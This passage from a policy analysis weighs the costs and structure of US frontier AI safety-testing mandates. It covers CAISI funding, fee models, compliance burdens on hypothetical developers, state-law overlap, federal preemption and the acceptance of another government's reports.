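The government's costs could exceed what developers spend on compliance. The June discussion draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Congress would still have to appropriate that money, since an authorisation only permits it to do so. If five developers each spent $5 million on compliance, their total would be $25 million.

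Taxpayers could pay, on the grounds that they benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. Developers could also pay through fees, but the amount each owes would depend on how the fee is set. If five developers split $100 million equally, Elm would owe $20 million, which is 3.3% of its revenue and four times its compliance bill. If the fee were proportional to revenue, and the covered developers earned a combined $200 billion, Elm would owe $300,000 and Dogwood $23.5 million.

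For fiscal year 2026, the FDA charges about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, but a small company can ask it to waive the fee for its first application. A similar waiver would help new AI developers, though the agency overseeing AI testing shouldn't depend on fees from so few companies that it becomes afraid to lose one. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify who pays for compliance, although the blueprint's effect on new companies depends on this.

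### The critics' case

The figures for Elm support one of the main objections to testing mandates, that they protect large companies from small ones. The trade group CCIA is among those making it. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that inconsistent state rules could impose particularly heavy costs on smaller businesses and lead some services to withdraw from a state (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Institute for Security and Technology raises a related concern, describing audits and pre-release tests as a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier.

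Privacy law offers some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites used before and after the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. The regulation applied to companies of all sizes, whereas frontier AI laws mostly exempt small ones.

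The exemptions address much of the objection. Representative Franklin, who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that it lets smaller companies spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). California made a similar concession while SB 53 was in the legislature, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no testing duty under either measure.

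Compliance costs alone are unlikely to keep a company out of frontier AI, even one just big enough to lose the exemptions. The cost of computing and researchers is a far greater barrier. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier could have revenue of about $17 million a year, and $5 million in compliance costs would take 30% of it. But the same company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so compliance would be only 1.5% of its annual spending.

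Supporters also argue that developers already do much of what the laws require. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the new reports to overlap with the model cards that most leading developers already published. But it noted that companies were inconsistent about the cards' timing and content, and that no major developer published risk assessments of models it used only internally. Existing practice therefore lowers the added cost, but more for established companies than for new ones, which still have to write a framework and hire testers. A free template and a shared set of tests from CAISI would reduce this advantage.

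CCIA also argued in October 2025 that an outside audit would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", and that the EU's code lets companies assess their models internally. The code allows this only as an exception to its rule on outside evaluators. The Gujarat trial suggests that an audit can reduce harm if the auditor has a reason to be honest. CCIA's objection is strongest against an audit that only checks whether a company followed an undemanding framework.

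Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reports. She is arguing for one national standard, not against testing itself. Others would object to any delay from testing, especially since foreign developers of open-weight models may ignore American rules.

A 30-day wait would delay the public release of American models by 30 days. The delay wouldn't grow with each new model, because a developer can train the next one during the wait. If Dogwood launches a model every six months, it could keep doing so under the mandate. The delay could grow if Dogwood needed the postponed revenue or customers' feedback to build the next model, or if the tests took engineers away from research. A rich developer could probably avoid most of that, but the risk is greater if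 officials can keep extending the wait.

Critics also fear that light duties will grow heavier. The Reason Foundation warns that if SB 53's reports become routine paperwork, legislators may turn to stricter measures. Recent legislation gives this concern some support. California dropped from SB 53 a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, but Illinois then adopted one that starts in 2028. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits of the use of AI to build new AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of AI law.

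But legislators have also made their demands lighter. SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, and New York cut its fines before they took effect. An expiry date could also limit the growth of these duties. Under the June discussion draft, the disclosure and audit duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This would make Congress look at the evidence again, but few firms would invest in learning to audit frontier models if the work might soon disappear. A compulsory review after three years, with published figures on costs and on the dangers the tests found, would be less disruptive.

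### How much the laws overlap

A developer may have to answer to several governments about the same model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, except that Illinois also requires an audit.

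| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU code (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No | From 2028 | Yes | No, but outside evaluators test many models |

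*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) notes that New York exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has neither limit and, unlike New York's, protects whistleblowers.

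Developers can handle most of these differences at little cost. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California normally within 15 days, so a developer that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It can also publish one framework that covers the topics required by every state. The Reason Foundation's description of a patchwork partly reflects an earlier version of New York's law, which had different thresholds.

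The patchwork of state laws could still get worse. CSIS lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the Reason Foundation says Michigan's would apply to companies based on their spending, with no computing threshold. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States* (2026). In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the danger "the 50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

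The cost depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. Suppose Elm spends $300,000 preparing its documents for one state, and each adaptation for a nearly identical law costs a tenth of that. Elm would spend $360,000 for three states and about $1.8 million for all 50. If every state had an unrelated law, the total would be $15 million, or 2.5% of Elm's revenue.

Some of the critics' best examples of conflict come from other areas of law. Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use for this. Megan Stokes of CCIA, quoted in CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*, worries about conflicting rules for chatbots, education and therapy as well as frontier models. A frontier testing law wouldn't remove the conflicts in those other areas, so Congress shouldn't count their costs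 as savings from preempting state testing duties.

### Preemption

Congress could remove most of the duplication by overriding the states' laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must be preemptive because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". If three states and the federal government each required Elm to buy a $1 million audit, preemption would cut its bill from $4 million to $1 million. But only Illinois has passed such a requirement so far, which makes most of that saving hypothetical.

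As introduced, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause exempts generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for children, and states' own purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The earlier discussion draft went further and would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Saxena reports that it would have preempted California's law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of its law on watermarking AI content. Neither law duplicates a safety test, so preempting them would reduce companies' costs by removing a protection rather than repeated work.

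A state that can't act on AI also can't respond to new dangers from it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who plans to reintroduce his AI bill, told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress but let states keep control of issues such as fraud and children's safety.

The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. The Institute for Security and Technology fears a gap between the end of state duties and the start of working federal ones. That gap could last for years while the government develops tests and finds qualified assessors. The Institute also expects years of litigation if Congress preempts state rules on "the same frontier safety risks", OpenAI's phrase, without defining it. Companies would then pay lawyers to find out which laws still applied, and lose some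 of the certainty that preemption is supposed to provide. The safest approach is to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty is working, as suggested for audits.

### A federal minimum

Trahan's revision would displace only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois also wants Congress to build on state laws without overriding them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center goes further, arguing that Congress should match the strongest state protections. States would then have little reason to add their own, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts.

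A federal minimum saves less than full preemption. If one state required $200,000 of work beyond the federal audit, Elm would pay $1.2 million. Because developers usually release a model nationwide at once, the strictest state could set the rule for everyone. That protects people in states that never pass a law, but it lets one legislature impose costs on companies and customers elsewhere.

Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state requires one within 24 hours but only if someone is injured. The state's deadline is shorter, but its rule covers fewer incidents. Federal health-privacy rules also let stricter state laws stand, and they define "more stringent". Congress could write a similar definition and compare the laws duty by duty. The state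 could then keep its 24-hour deadline for injuries, and the federal deadline would cover the rest.

### Accepting another government's report

The three states have created a way to avoid some duplicate work. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also breaks state law, so the state can still sue.

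California and New York offer this only for incident reports. Illinois also offers it for frameworks and audits. If all three states accepted a federal audit, Elm would pay $1 million plus the small cost of three declarations, almost the same as under preemption. States would keep their laws and their power to enforce them. There would also be no gap while the federal system started up, because developers couldn't choose federal compliance until a suitable federal rule existed.

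But state officials decide which federal rules qualify, so a developer can't be sure of the saving. One state might reject an audit that the other two accept. The arrangement also covers only federal rules, so it doesn't let a developer use a report written for Illinois in New York. Congress could combine the second and third approaches by setting a federal minimum and requiring states to accept the federal report or audit for everything it covers. A stricter state could then ask only for the extra work its law required. This seems better than full preemption, because it would remove most of the repeated work and still let states respond to dangers that Congress has missed.

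Acceptance between the United States and the EU would take longer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the EU code and the American laws don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A 1998 agreement was meant to let the two governments rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA didn't recognise every EU country's inspectors until 2019. In the meantime, the Commerce Department could arrange its reporting forms in the same order as the EU code, so developers could reuse their test results and explanations and add only what each government required.
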